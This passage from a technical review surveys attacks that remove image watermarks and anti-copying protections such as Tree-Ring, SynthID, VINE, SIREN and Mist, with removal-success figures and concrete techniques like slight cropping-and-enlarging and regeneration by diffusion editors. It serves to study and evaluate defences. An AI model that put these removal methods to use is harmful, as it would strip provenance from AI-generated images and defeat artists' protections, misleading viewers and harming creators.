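These results show that existing detectors fail on the rebuilt pictures, but not that the information is gone. At such low noise, the theorem doesn't rule out that a better detector, perhaps one trained on rebuilt pictures, could still read some of the marks. The theorem applies only to marks with a limited Euclidean norm, which is why Zhao and colleagues suggest moving to semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring.

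### The NeurIPS 2024 removal challenge

A public competition later tested newer watermarks against entrants trying to remove them. It ran from 18 July to 31 October and had two tracks, according to the contest page, NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible*. Entrants in the "black-box" track knew nothing about the watermarks, while those in the "beige-box" track knew which methods the organisers had used but not the exact parameters.

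The organisers received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by Ding, An and colleagues, reports that the top five teams in each track removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping image quality high. People checked the final rankings.

*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. Each track had 300 watermarked images. The organisers used 10,000 unwatermarked images to set the detection threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A separate quality score, where lower was better, combined eight automated measures.

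| Track and team | Marks still detected | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, first place | 4.3% | 0.136 |
| Black-box, second place | 6.3% | 0.158 |
| Black-box, third place | 8.7% | 0.177 |
| Beige-box, first place | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| Beige-box, second place | 5.0% | 0.176 |
| Beige-box, third place | 12.7% | 0.222 |

The winning team's 4.3% is 13 of the 300 pictures. Knowing the method made little difference to that team's result, but the comparison is rough because the tracks used different pictures.

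Half of the beige-box images carried a modified version of StegaStamp, the scheme that had best resisted removal in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and the other half carried a variant of Tree-Ring. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), by a fifth-place team that knew about the scheme, reports removing the StegaStamp mark from all 150 test images with a quality score of 0.130.

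The contest gave entrants feedback, which Zhao and colleagues had ruled out. Teams could submit up to five times a day to each track and see their scores. Someone removing a watermark from a single picture might not be able to check against the real detector whether the attempt had worked, but a company that offers a public detector provides this kind of feedback.

### SynthID-Image and its threat model

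All of these tests used watermarks whose code is public. Google keeps SynthID-Image private, and by the time Gowal and colleagues described it in 2025, it was marking all of Google's AI-generated images. An encoder adds the mark after a model has finished the picture, so Google can use one watermark for all its present and future models. A mark built into the generation process would tie the detector to a particular model. But any change to a finished picture can lower its quality.

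Gowal and colleagues compared the quality and robustness of SynthID-O, a version for outside partners that stores 136 bits in a 512 × 512 picture, with those of published schemes. They collected 10,000 ratings for each scheme from people who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most. The researchers then applied 30 everyday alterations to 10,000 photographs and measured detection at an average false-positive rate of 0.1%.

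| Watermark | All alterations | Added noise | Spatial changes | Combined alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 99.1% | 67.6% | 84.7% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 100% | 25.5% | 49.7% |

StegaStamp's strong signal survived noise in every picture, but the detector often missed it after a spatial change. A watermark's robustness can therefore depend on the type of processing, which a single robustness score doesn't show.

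Gowal and colleagues cover regeneration separately from these everyday alterations, in their threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Attackers may want to remove a mark, or to forge one so that a real photograph appears to be AI-made. They may have access to only the public service or to the full model, and some may have both marked and unmarked versions of the same picture, which makes removal much easier. Their tools include regeneration, adversarial perturbations and stand-in detectors that they train themselves.

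Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. They aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale, a more modest goal than stopping one determined person from cleaning one picture. They say they tested SynthID-Image against regeneration by weak, ready-made models such as autoencoders and ensured it was robust, but they report no such result for diffusion models. Cao, Li and colleagues (*MARKNULL*, 2026) ran a small outside test on 20 images. Plain autoencoder reconstruction removed none of the SynthID marks, and every other attack they tried removed all of them.

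Unlike an artist using Glaze, a watermark's owner can respond to new attacks after a picture is published. The mark in the picture is fixed, but Gowal and colleagues note that they can update their detector at any time. This partly offsets the remover's second-mover advantage. It helps only if some trace of the mark survives regeneration, and the updated detector must still detect every version of the watermark that Google has released.

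Google has also explored a method that needs no hidden mark. It stores a compact numerical description of each generated picture, called a fingerprint, and compares other pictures with the collection. A regenerated picture still looks like the original, so it could match the stored fingerprint even after the watermark is gone. But different pictures that look alike can also match by mistake, and these errors become more common as the collection grows. Gowal and colleagues say the system would therefore need rules on how long to keep each fingerprint, so an older picture might no longer have one to match.

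## Watermarks carried by an image's content

The removal theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers watermarks that keep the marked picture within a limited Euclidean distance of the unmarked one. A semantic watermark can exceed that limit by a wide margin because it changes what the picture shows. If a generator moves a tree or turns a head, the pixels there change completely, although neither version looks altered. Suppose a typical colour value in a 512 × 512 picture changes by a fifth of the full range. The distance is then about 177, compared with 9.5 for the faint mark in the earlier example, and the guarantee requires proportionally more noise.

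A remover also has to keep the picture's composition, which carries the mark. This shows only that the theorem doesn't apply to semantic watermarks, not that they are robust.

### Tree-Ring, a pattern in the starting noise

If a diffusion model adds no randomness after the starting noise, the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. A company running the generator can therefore hide a mark in the noise. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) apply a Fourier transform to the noise, which describes it as a mixture of coarse and fine waves. They set the coarsest waves to fixed values, called the key, then reverse the transform and generate a picture as usual. The method needs no extra training.

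To find the mark, a detector has to work back from the finished picture to the noise. It runs the sampler, known as DDIM, in the opposite direction:

$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the model's noise estimate at the current level, and $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean picture that this estimate implies. The formula reuses the estimate for the next, noisier level, which works if neighbouring steps are similar. The detector doesn't have the prompt, but Wen and colleagues found that it could still recover the noise well enough.

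The detector then compares the recovered waves $y_i$ with the key $k_i$:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i |k_i-y_i|^2$$

The detector computes the variance $\sigma^2$ from the picture itself. For an unmarked picture, the recovered noise is close to Gaussian, so $\eta$ follows a known distribution. A very small $\eta$ means the match is unlikely to be chance, and the detector can report how unlikely.

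Wen and colleagues chose the pattern to survive everyday edits. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, so a ring of equal values stays the same. A key made only of zeros also survives shifts and cropping, but it makes the noise look less random, and every company using one would have the same key. A key of random values looks most like ordinary noise but doesn't survive rotation. The version with several rings, each with its own randomly chosen value, is a compromise.

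These symmetries are exact for the noise, but users rotate the finished picture. Wen and colleagues reported that the symmetries carry over to the picture, while *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the method, found that they do not. It measured the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After rotation, this chance was 0.935 in the original study and 0.463 in the reproduction. After blurring, the results were much closer, at 0.999 and 0.965. According to the reproduction, the symmetries fail to carry over because rotating the pixels doesn't simply rotate the picture's latent representation. The problem persisted with another version of Stable Diffusion and another sampler.

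### Tree-Ring under regeneration

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested Tree-Ring against the same kinds of regeneration that had removed nearly all of the RivaGAN and DwtDctSvd marks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still found at least 99.4% of marked pictures after regeneration by either of two autoencoders, and at least 99.8% after regeneration by a diffusion model. Tree-Ring marks probably survive because the coarse waves in the noise influence the picture's layout, which regeneration preserves.

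However, they tried only one strength of each treatment on Tree-Ring, while they had tested the pixel-level marks against a range of strengths, including diffusion with much more noise. The results show that Tree-Ring withstands moderate regeneration, but don't establish whether it would withstand stronger regeneration that still leaves a usable picture.

Zhao and colleagues call Tree-Ring a "visible" watermark because a marked picture differs so much from the unmarked one, while Wen and colleagues call it the first truly invisible one. Both descriptions are defensible, since the two pictures do differ, but a viewer never sees the unmarked one, which is only what the generator would have made from ordinary noise. This kind of mark has to be set during generation, so it can't protect an existing photograph or painting.

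A neural network may easily learn to recognise a mark that people cannot see. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) trained an image classifier on marked and unmarked pictures, and it quickly learned to recognise Tree-Ring. An attacker can use such a classifier as a stand-in for the real detector and compute a small adversarial perturbation against it. In their tests, this removed Tree-Ring with little effect on image quality. The winning team in the NeurIPS contest also removed nearly all the marks in the track that included a variant of Tree-Ring.

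### The pseudorandom-code watermark

Gunn and colleagues also hide their mark in the starting noise, but without a fixed pattern. In the version of Stable Diffusion they used, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their method keeps the size of each number and sets its sign:

$$z_i=c_i\,|y_i|$$

The $y_i$ are ordinary random noise, and $c$ is a codeword, a sequence of +1s and −1s. If the codeword looks like a series of coin flips, the resulting noise looks ordinary too.

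The codeword comes from a pseudorandom code that Christ and Gunn developed earlier. The secret key is a long list of small groups of positions. In a codeword, the signs in nearly every group multiply to +1, while in a random sequence this is true of only about half the groups. Anyone with the key can detect the mark by counting the groups that pass. Without the key, finding the groups is meant to be computationally infeasible. Each picture gets a new codeword, so a classifier has no common pattern to learn, and the one tested did not learn to detect the mark.

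To check a picture, the detector encodes it into the latent space, runs diffusion backwards without the prompt, and reads the signs. Even for an unedited picture, only about 90% of them match the original. The code tolerates such errors, but its tolerance falls quickly as errors increase. If each sign flips independently with probability $p$, a group of $t$ signs passes with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+(1-2p)^t\big)$$

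For groups of three, this is about 76% when a tenth of the signs are wrong, 56% when a quarter are wrong and 50.003% when 48% are wrong. With 10,000 groups, the percentage would vary by about half a point by chance, so the first two cases are easy to distinguish from random signs, but the third is not distinguishable. Larger groups are harder for an outsider to find but less tolerant of errors.

Gunn and colleagues prove that if the code is secure, no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked pictures, however many it requests. The mark therefore can't lower any quality score that a computer can calculate efficiently. Tree-Ring has no such guarantee, and Gunn and colleagues measured a reduction in both quality and variety when it was used.

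The settings they used in practice don't meet the conditions of the proof, and they warn against relying on those settings where undetectability is critical. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) reports that later cryptanalysis distinguished the practical version of the code from random signs in about $2^{22}$ (roughly four million) operations, which is very little work for a computer.

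Gunn and colleagues report that none of the ten kinds of removal they tried worked without significantly degrading the picture. They describe their mark as the most robust of the three that affect quality least, but simple processing defeats the other two, DwtDctSvd and a close relative. Goonatilake and Ateniese provide a more direct comparison with pixel-level marks. They ran the regeneration method of Zhao and colleagues on 186 pictures with the pseudorandom-code mark, and it removed the mark from two.

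### A random walk away from the mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can resist every attacker, wherever it is hidden. Their attacker needs only an unmarked picture that answers the prompt equally well, which doesn't have to be a version of the same picture. Similarly, a student who wants to hide the use of AI can submit any essay that would earn the same grade, even if it isn't a rewording of the original.

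The attacker starts from the marked picture, makes a small random change, and keeps the result if its quality is at least as high as the original's. Repeating this produces a random walk through pictures of at least that quality. After enough steps, the current picture hardly depends on the starting one. The secret key influenced only the starting picture, so the final picture is almost independent of the key. A detector with a false-positive rate of $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ therefore flags it with probability at most about $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

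The argument has two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether a picture is as good as the one they started with.
2. The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and these changes connect the good pictures well enough for the walk to forget its starting point.

The attacker can discard any change that spoils the picture, so if half of them do, the attack takes about twice as many attempts. The attacker doesn't need the key, the name of the watermarking scheme, or a model as good as the one that made the picture.

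The simplest version of the theorem gives a success rate of about $(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, or 45% for a detector with a 10% false-positive rate. The rate is halved because this version assumes the walk mixes only among pictures of at least median quality, so it guarantees nothing for a starting picture below that. If the walk also mixes among lower-quality pictures, the success rate approaches $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, the highest possible.

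The second assumption is harder to check. The number of attempts depends on how long the walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, which the theorem doesn't specify. Zhang and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but a generator can't watermark such an answer either, because watermarking requires several good answers to choose from.

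The theorem also measures quality only against the prompt. That suits someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood. But someone who wants to pass off a particular picture as genuine may need the result to stay close to it, and all the pictures close enough might carry the watermark. Zhang and colleagues say a watermark may be able to resist attackers who can change the output only by a limited amount.

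### Tests of the random walk

Most of the experiments used text. Llama 2, an open language model, wrote continuations of news articles, watermarked using three different schemes. A weaker model, T5, then repeatedly replaced short passages, while a program trained on human preferences rejected changes that made the text worse. The detection scores, measured in standard deviations above the average expected for unmarked text, fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three final scores are below 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, though most uses of watermarks need a stricter one.

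GPT-4 compared the texts before and after each successful attack on a scale from −1 to 1, and rated the originals only slightly better, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09. When T5 wrote 40 whole articles by itself, GPT-4 scored Llama 2's version as much better every time. The attacker had therefore used T5 to alter Llama 2's text while keeping most of its quality, which T5 couldn't have produced by itself.

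In the image tests, the attacker used a diffusion model to repaint small random patches. The average probability that a watermark match was due to chance rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature, a watermark built into the generator's decoder, and from about 0.00002 to 0.206 for an older default watermark in Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the generators. Neither watermark changes an image's composition, so the tests provide little evidence about semantic watermarks.

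Goonatilake and Ateniese later ran the walk against the pseudorandom-code mark, which is a better test, and removed the mark from all 123 pictures. But in a separate sample of 100, only 47 stayed within their fidelity limit, an LPIPS distance of 0.35 from the marked picture. The walk does reach unmarked pictures, as the theorem predicts, but they often differ a lot from the one the attacker started with.

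### What stronger models change

Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. This is clearest for judging quality. In 2023 they could use a language model to grade text, but they needed a specially trained scoring model to steer the walk on images. A model that can both generate good images and interpret them should be able to grade them, since checking a result is usually no harder than producing it.

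Better editing models help satisfy part of the second assumption, because more of their changes preserve quality and the attacker wastes fewer attempts. Whether the walk ends up independent of its starting point depends instead on how the good pictures are connected and how far each change moves. A very good editor that preserves composition could even leave the walk near its start.

A thought experiment in the paper suggests a more direct way for stronger models to help attackers. If a model could follow a prompt with any extra condition, an attacker could choose a condition that only one good answer satisfies. The model would then have no freedom to hide a watermark. Models in November 2023 could not follow such conditions.

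Gunn and colleagues note a simpler limit. Someone who can already generate equally good pictures without a watermark has no reason to remove one.

### The limit at half the bits

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) calculate how much damage code-based watermarks such as Gunn and colleagues' can take. The random-walk theorem doesn't specify this limit.

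Their proof replaces each bit of a marked sequence with a fresh coin flip. About half of the bits change, and the result is a random sequence unrelated to the key. A detector with few false alarms has to reject random sequences, so whatever its computing power, it can't also be robust to this much damage, which would require accepting this one. For a code with $q$ symbols, random replacement changes a share of $1-1/q$, so the limit for four symbols is three quarters.

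Allowing more false alarms doesn't help much, because a detector that accepts a share $c$ of random sequences still misses nearly $1-c$ of the damaged ones.

The limit concerns what a detector can guarantee against every pattern of independent changes, and some larger changes are harmless. If an attacker flipped every bit, for instance, a detector could flip them back. Below one half, a guarantee is possible. Francati and colleagues describe a simple code that achieves it by using the codeword itself as the key and accepting any sequence that differs from it in up to slightly less than half of its positions.

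They then looked for ordinary edits that would push Gunn and colleagues' watermark to this limit. The table gives the share of signs that differed from the original before error correction.

| Change to the marked picture | Signs that differed |
|---|---|
| None | About 10% |
| Noise, blur or colour changes | At most 26% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 32% |
| Shrinking, then enlarging to the old size | 12.1% |
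| Cropping, then adding a black border | 16.7% |
| Cropping, then enlarging to the old size | About 50% |
| Shrinking, then adding a black border | About 50% |

The mark survived noise, blur, colour changes and compression, even when these visibly damaged the picture. But trimming a narrow border and enlarging the rest, which requires no generative model, made the mark unreadable in every one of more than a thousand trials and hardly changed the picture's appearance.

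Francati and colleagues attribute this to resampling, since enlarging a picture recalculates every pixel. A different cause seems likelier, because shrinking and re-enlarging also recalculates every pixel but left nearly 88% of the signs intact in their tests. The two edits that reached 50% errors both change the size of the picture's content within the frame, so the detector looks for each sign in the wrong place. The signs may be displaced rather than lost. If so, a detector that guessed the crop and reversed it might reduce the errors to around 16.7%, the rate for cropping with a border, and the code can correct that many. The paper reports no test of this, and trying many crops would take time and cause more false alarms.

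Some of the information also survived in the one example they show in detail, in which 48.07% of the signs differed. An unrelated codeword would differ in 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, so the match is almost five standard deviations better than chance. A company that had stored the codeword for each picture could have recognised this one. The detector that Gunn and colleagues designed stores only the key, and the calculation for groups of three shows that it has almost no usable signal at that error rate.

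The researchers acknowledge that cropping is not the independent random damage their theorem describes, so the experiment is better evidence about this detector's sensitivity to position than about the theoretical limit. StegaStamp was similarly vulnerable to spatial changes.

### Traces that removers leave behind

Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that watermark removal should also be judged on "forensic stealth", meaning that nobody can tell the output from ordinary pictures. Researchers usually test only whether the detector misses the mark and whether the picture still looks good. But people mostly remove watermarks so that a picture can pass as ordinary, which it can't do if the removal itself is recognisable.

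Six image classifiers, each trained on ordinary pictures and the output of a different remover, detected between 99.1% and 99.95% of the processed pictures with false alarms set to about 1%. A single classifier trained on all six removers detected 97.6%.

For five of the removers, they also checked all three requirements on the same 150 pictures each, all with the pseudorandom-code mark.

| Remover | Mark removed | Close to the original | Missed by the classifier | All three |
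|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker, which optimises changes to the pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+, regeneration guided by the picture's content | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA, which alters the recovered latent representation | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk (Zhang and colleagues) | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Under the usual two requirements, 317 of the 750 pictures would count as successes, but only one does when the third is added. The table also shows that UnMarker removed the watermark from every picture while staying within the fidelity limit.

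### What the classifiers recognise

Classifiers can score well for irrelevant reasons, such as differences in file format. Files processed by UnMarker were on average larger than clean ones, and file size alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers converted every picture to an uncompressed format, file size no longer helped separate the groups, but the classifier's score stayed at 0.9998. They also applied the same everyday edits to both groups and put all versions of a picture in either the training set or the test set.

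The classifiers might instead recognise any picture that has been through a generative model. As a control, Goonatilake and Ateniese passed clean pictures through lighter versions of the removers' processing, such as encoding and decoding without a removal step. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them. Because the processing was lighter, this doesn't rule out that the classifiers respond to heavy generative processing in general. If they do, someone who restores an old family photograph with a diffusion model might be wrongly suspected of removing a watermark.

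A classifier also cannot show that a picture ever carried a mark. If marked and unmarked pictures are indistinguishable without the key, they remain so after both go through the same remover. The researchers therefore recommend treating a positive result as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. This caution is essential at a 1% false-positive rate. If one picture in a thousand had been through a remover, a classifier that caught 99% of those pictures would still be wrong about roughly ten of every eleven it flagged.

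JPEG recompression weakens the traces. The classifier detected 70% of the recompressed UnMarker pictures at a 1% false-positive rate and 41% at 0.1%. Cropping, rotation and colour changes made no difference.

### Who moves second

Each classifier needs many examples of a remover's output, and the study doesn't show that a classifier would recognise a remover it wasn't trained on, so a new or private tool could go unnoticed at first. But the defender now has some of the advantage of moving second, because the traces in a published cleaned picture are fixed. A platform can train a classifier on that remover later and check old pictures again.

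An experiment with CtrlRegen+ supports this. Goonatilake and Ateniese added adversarial perturbations to 6,000 of its outputs, and 99.97% then fooled the existing classifier. But a new classifier trained on the perturbed images separated them perfectly from clean ones. When Goonatilake and Ateniese computed new perturbations against each newly trained classifier, at most 1.4% succeeded. They didn't check whether the watermark was still absent from the perturbed images.

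They also used two of their own classifiers to steer the random walk towards images that look unprocessed. Of the 30 resulting images, 26 had lost the watermark, but a third classifier, not used in the search, flagged all 26 as processed. It did not flag the other four, which still carried the watermark.

### Why traceless removal is possible in principle

These failures don't mean that every remover must leave a trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe an ideal one. They divide a picture into content $s$, which the remover has to keep, and detail $c$, which it may replace without exceeding the fidelity limit. For given content, clean detail follows a distribution $R_s$ and marked detail a distribution $M_{k,s}$ that depends on the key $k$. The remover replaces $c$ by a random rule $T_s$ that satisfies

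$$\int M_{k,s}(dc)\;T_s(c,A)=R_s(A)$$

for every key and every set $A$ of possible details. In words, marked detail goes in and detail with exactly the clean distribution comes out. Since the content hasn't changed, the remover's outputs as a whole have the same distribution as clean pictures. No test can then flag them more often than it flags clean pictures, even with the key and unlimited computing power.

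A toy case shows that such a rule can exist. If the watermark is stored in bits that would otherwise be random, and changing those bits barely affects the picture, the remover can simply replace them with new random bits. Nobody knows how to build the equivalent for Stable Diffusion. That would require knowing which details are replaceable and how they vary in ordinary pictures with the same content.

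The proof also assumes that the watermark leaves the distribution of content unchanged for every key. This is plausible for a faint pattern in the pixels, but a semantic watermark may violate it, because the composition that the remover has to keep can itself depend on the key. The idealised remover therefore threatens pixel-level marks more than marks carried by content.

Watermark removal can also look like ordinary editing. Cropping and enlarging a picture leaves statistical traces, but people often do this for innocent reasons, so the traces don't show whether someone meant to remove a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese acknowledge this. Their forensic approach works best against removers that alter a picture in unusual ways, and it is little help against the simple crop that defeated the pseudorandom-code watermark.

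## General image editors asked to denoise protected images

Researchers designed most of the removers in the earlier cases for a particular kind of protection. Pleimling and colleagues tested whether removing protections still requires such tools. They gave protected images to ordinary image editors with a short written request to denoise or smooth them, then checked whether the protections still worked. They conclude that removal no longer requires a purpose-built attack, contrary to the usual assumption.

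### One method, six protections

The eight case studies cover six protections. In four of the studies, the researchers measured how the editors affected a protection. In the other four, they compared the editors with purpose-built removers from other teams. They chose protections with strong published results and public code, and used no knowledge of how each one works.

Four of the editors were diffusion models with public weights: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which range from about 0.9 to 12 billion parameters. Each adds noise to a picture's latent representation, then rebuilds it, guided by a text prompt. The fifth was GPT-4o's image model, which OpenAI also sells as GPT Image 1. Its price limited its use to subsets of the pictures, which in two case studies were those an open model had failed to clean.

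Pleimling and colleagues give four reasons why general image editors should work as denoisers. The models operate in a latent space and were trained mostly on clean pictures. They also take account of the wider picture when they redraw a small area, which helps them separate noise from real detail. Finally, the prompt asks for noise removal, so a model that follows instructions well should remove more noise.

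UnGANable protects photographs of faces from deepfakes made with a generative adversarial network. To make such a deepfake, a forger first searches for the code that makes the network generate the person's face (inversion), then changes the code to alter the expression, for example. UnGANable's perturbation leads the search to a code that generates a different person's face.

SIREN lets an owner show that someone trained a generator on their pictures, but it doesn't try to prevent the training. It adds a pattern that the generator learns along with the pictures, and the owner can then look for that pattern in the generator's output.

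VINE, a watermark for finished pictures, puts its signal into coarse patterns because image editors mostly redraw fine detail. According to *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), VINE's developers built SDXL into the program that embeds the mark and used blur in place of generative edits during training.

The remaining three protections are Mist, Tree-Ring and the pseudorandom-code watermark. The table gives the main results for every protection except Mist, which needed other measures. Successful removal raises the figure for UnGANable and lowers the figures for the others.

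| Protection | What the figures count | No removal | General editor | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces that match after inversion | 0% | 77.8% (Stable Diffusion 3) | 63.3% (smoothing) |
| Pseudorandom code | Marks detected, 0.001% false positives | 100% | 25.8% (FLUX) | 28.0% (DiffPure) |
| VINE | Marks detected, 0.1% false positives | 100% | 87.8% (FLUX) | 6.6% (cropping) |
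| SIREN | Tests that trace the training pictures | 100% | 1.6% (FLUX) | 10.1% (DiffPure) |
| Tree-Ring | Marks detected, 1% false positives | 100% | 68.1% (GPT-4o) | 17.6% (UnMarker with cropping) |

For the pseudorandom code, VINE and SIREN, the table shows results for FLUX because the researchers thought it best balanced removal and picture quality, although SDXL removed more of all three.

The editors succeed most clearly against SIREN, though this result depends on a strict test. SIREN examines 30 generated pictures at a time and reports a match only if the chance of a false alarm is below one in a billion. If any of the pattern survived, an owner who collected many more pictures from a suspect generator might still find it.

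### What a general editor adds to simpler methods

The case for needing a modern editor is weakest for UnGANable. Smoothing, which averages neighbouring pixels, already defeated this protection on 63.3% of faces (148 of 234). Stable Diffusion 3 defeated it on 34 more faces (182 in total), but smoothing kept the pictures slightly closer to the originals. GPT-4o then recovered only two of the 52 faces that remained protected.

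The margin is also small for the pseudorandom code. FLUX reduced detection to 25.8%, DiffPure to 28.0%, and one of the autoencoders that Zhao and colleagues had used for regeneration to 31.2%. DiffPure damaged the pictures much more than FLUX did. The autoencoder's pictures were as close to the marked ones as FLUX's, but scored worse on an automated measure of naturalness.

These figures seem to conflict with the earlier results for this watermark, which regeneration removed from only two of 186 pictures. The noise level probably explains much of the disagreement, since a moderate increase is enough to make most of the marks undetectable. FLUX left 98.2% of the marks detectable at the lowest of three noise levels, 25.8% at the middle level, which the main result uses, and 0.2% at the highest. PSNR fell from 32.4 to 28.0 and then 25.9 decibels across the same levels.

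VINE is the best evidence against the headline claim. FLUX left 87.8% of VINE's watermarks in place, while the older removers left at least 97.6%. Pleimling and colleagues then cropped 0.7% of each picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, which reduced detection to 6.6%. On a 512 × 512 picture, this crop removes one or two pixels from each side.

They conclude that VINE's signal is concentrated at the edges, where it sometimes leaves visible marks, and that cropping cuts it off. Results from Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, suggest that losing the edges is at most part of the explanation. After cropping and resizing, VINE's detector read 50.4% of the message bits correctly, about the same as guessing. But flipping the picture left to right, which discards no pixels, also reduced accuracy to 46.5%. The detector apparently needs each part of the signal in its expected place,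 as with the pseudorandom code. Blanking the border without resizing would distinguish between the two explanations.

Two other watermarks in the same test, TrustMark and WAM, were still at least 99.9% accurate after both changes. A watermark can therefore tolerate cropping if its developers plan for it, and VINE's failure isn't a reason to avoid hiding a mark in coarse patterns.

### The request and the noise level

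Each main result uses the best of eight requests. On UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 3's success ranged from 63.7% to 77.8% depending on the wording, and averaged 68.6%. The worst request beat smoothing by one picture. The researchers also chose the best setting for smoothing, so both methods benefited somewhat from hindsight.

They also chose the noise level separately for each protection by trying several and looking at the results. This matters more for watermarks than for faces, because a forger can see whether inversion produced the right person, but someone removing a watermark without access to the detector would have to guess the noise level. The results for FLUX show how much the outcome depends on this choice.

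The paper also tests the open models with no written request, which makes it possible to check the fourth of the researchers' reasons.

| Protection | FLUX with request | FLUX without | SDXL with request | SDXL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, faces matched | 76.1% | 76.1% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Pseudorandom code, marks detected | 25.8% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| VINE, marks detected | 87.8% | 95.6% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
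| SIREN, tests that trace | 1.6% | 47.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt to denoise the image helped FLUX a great deal against SIREN, but made little difference to SDXL except on UnGANable, where it made the results worse. The comparison also changes how strongly the model follows its prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of the words. For most combinations of model and protection, most of the effect came from adding noise and rebuilding the picture. The method is therefore similar to regeneration, but with a larger model and a text prompt.

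The claim that latent-space models purify better than pixel-space ones is also uncertain. Pleimling and colleagues base it on comparisons with DiffPure, which usually did worse. But the DiffPure models were also older and trained on narrower image datasets, so the latent space may not be the reason.

In three case studies, including UnGANable, the images were too small for the editors, so the researchers first enlarged them with a diffusion upscaler. The upscaler and the resizing that followed may account for part of the 77.8%.

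### Comparisons with purpose-built removers

Murtuza Jadliwala, one of the researchers, said in a University of Texas at San Antonio news article that if general models remove protections easily, "you don't need all these fancy attacks". Three of the four comparisons support a weaker version of this claim, and the fourth may too, depending on whether cropping counts.

INSIGHT, published in 2024, removes Mist's perturbation using a photograph of the protected picture, which records roughly what a person sees. It adjusts the digital file until a diffusion model represents the file and the photograph similarly. To compare removal methods, Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings after applying each method, then had CLIP sort the generated pictures into 40 styles. The correct style was among CLIP's top three for 1.3% of pictures with no removal, 48.2%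 with INSIGHT and 74.6% with FLUX.

FLUX clearly did better, but CLIP's top prediction was correct for only 4.1% of its pictures. The comparison includes no generator trained on unprotected paintings, so it doesn't show how much of the style FLUX recovered. The Glaze team's objections to the IMPRESS tests, about famous painters and CLIP scores, apply here too.

People judged the results for noisy upscaling and LightShed. The researchers treated protected photographs of cats with each removal method, then fine-tuned a generator on the treated photographs. In the first study, 15 participants compared its output with pictures from a generator trained on unprotected photographs. In the second, six participants compared GPT-4o's results with those of the two specialised removers. Three people judged each pair. Participants in the second study preferred GPT-4o's results in between 87% and 100%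 of pairs, depending on the question and the rival method.

These figures are hard to interpret because Mist did little measurable harm for a remover to undo, apart from adding noise. When no removal was used, participants always found the output from Mist-protected photographs noisier than the output from clean ones. On the other five questions, which covered distortion, detail, realism and how well the picture showed a cat, they preferred the clean version only 31% to 59% of the time. Noisy upscaling scored worse than no removal on those five questions. These percentages are all imprecise because each treatment had only 20 pairs.

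GPT-4o's output also beat the output from clean photographs on how well it showed a cat in more than 80% of pairs. GPT-4o must therefore have redrawn the photographs in a way that people liked, which is harmless if the goal is a nice picture of a cat. But someone who wants to copy an artist's brushwork or a particular face would be training on GPT-4o's version of it.

The same study found that LightShed failed to remove Mist. Participants preferred the clean version in more than 85% of pairs on every question. Foerster and colleagues, who built LightShed, report that it removes such perturbations effectively. Jadliwala is an author of both papers, so rivalry between teams probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Pleimling and colleagues used LightShed's published weights, but tested them on the latest version of Mist and changed LightShed's output size from 512 to 256 pixels. Either change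 could easily make LightShed fail, because it depends on its training examples. The result suggests that LightShed is brittle, but doesn't show that the original tests were wrong.

UnMarker removes watermarks by changing how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in a picture. On 91 pictures marked with Tree-Ring, its two versions without cropping left 90.1% and 95.6% of marks detectable, compared with 79.1% for FLUX and 68.1% for GPT-4o. When all the methods also cropped 10% of the picture, UnMarker's better version left 17.6% detectable, compared with 60.4% for FLUX and 56.0% for GPT-4o.

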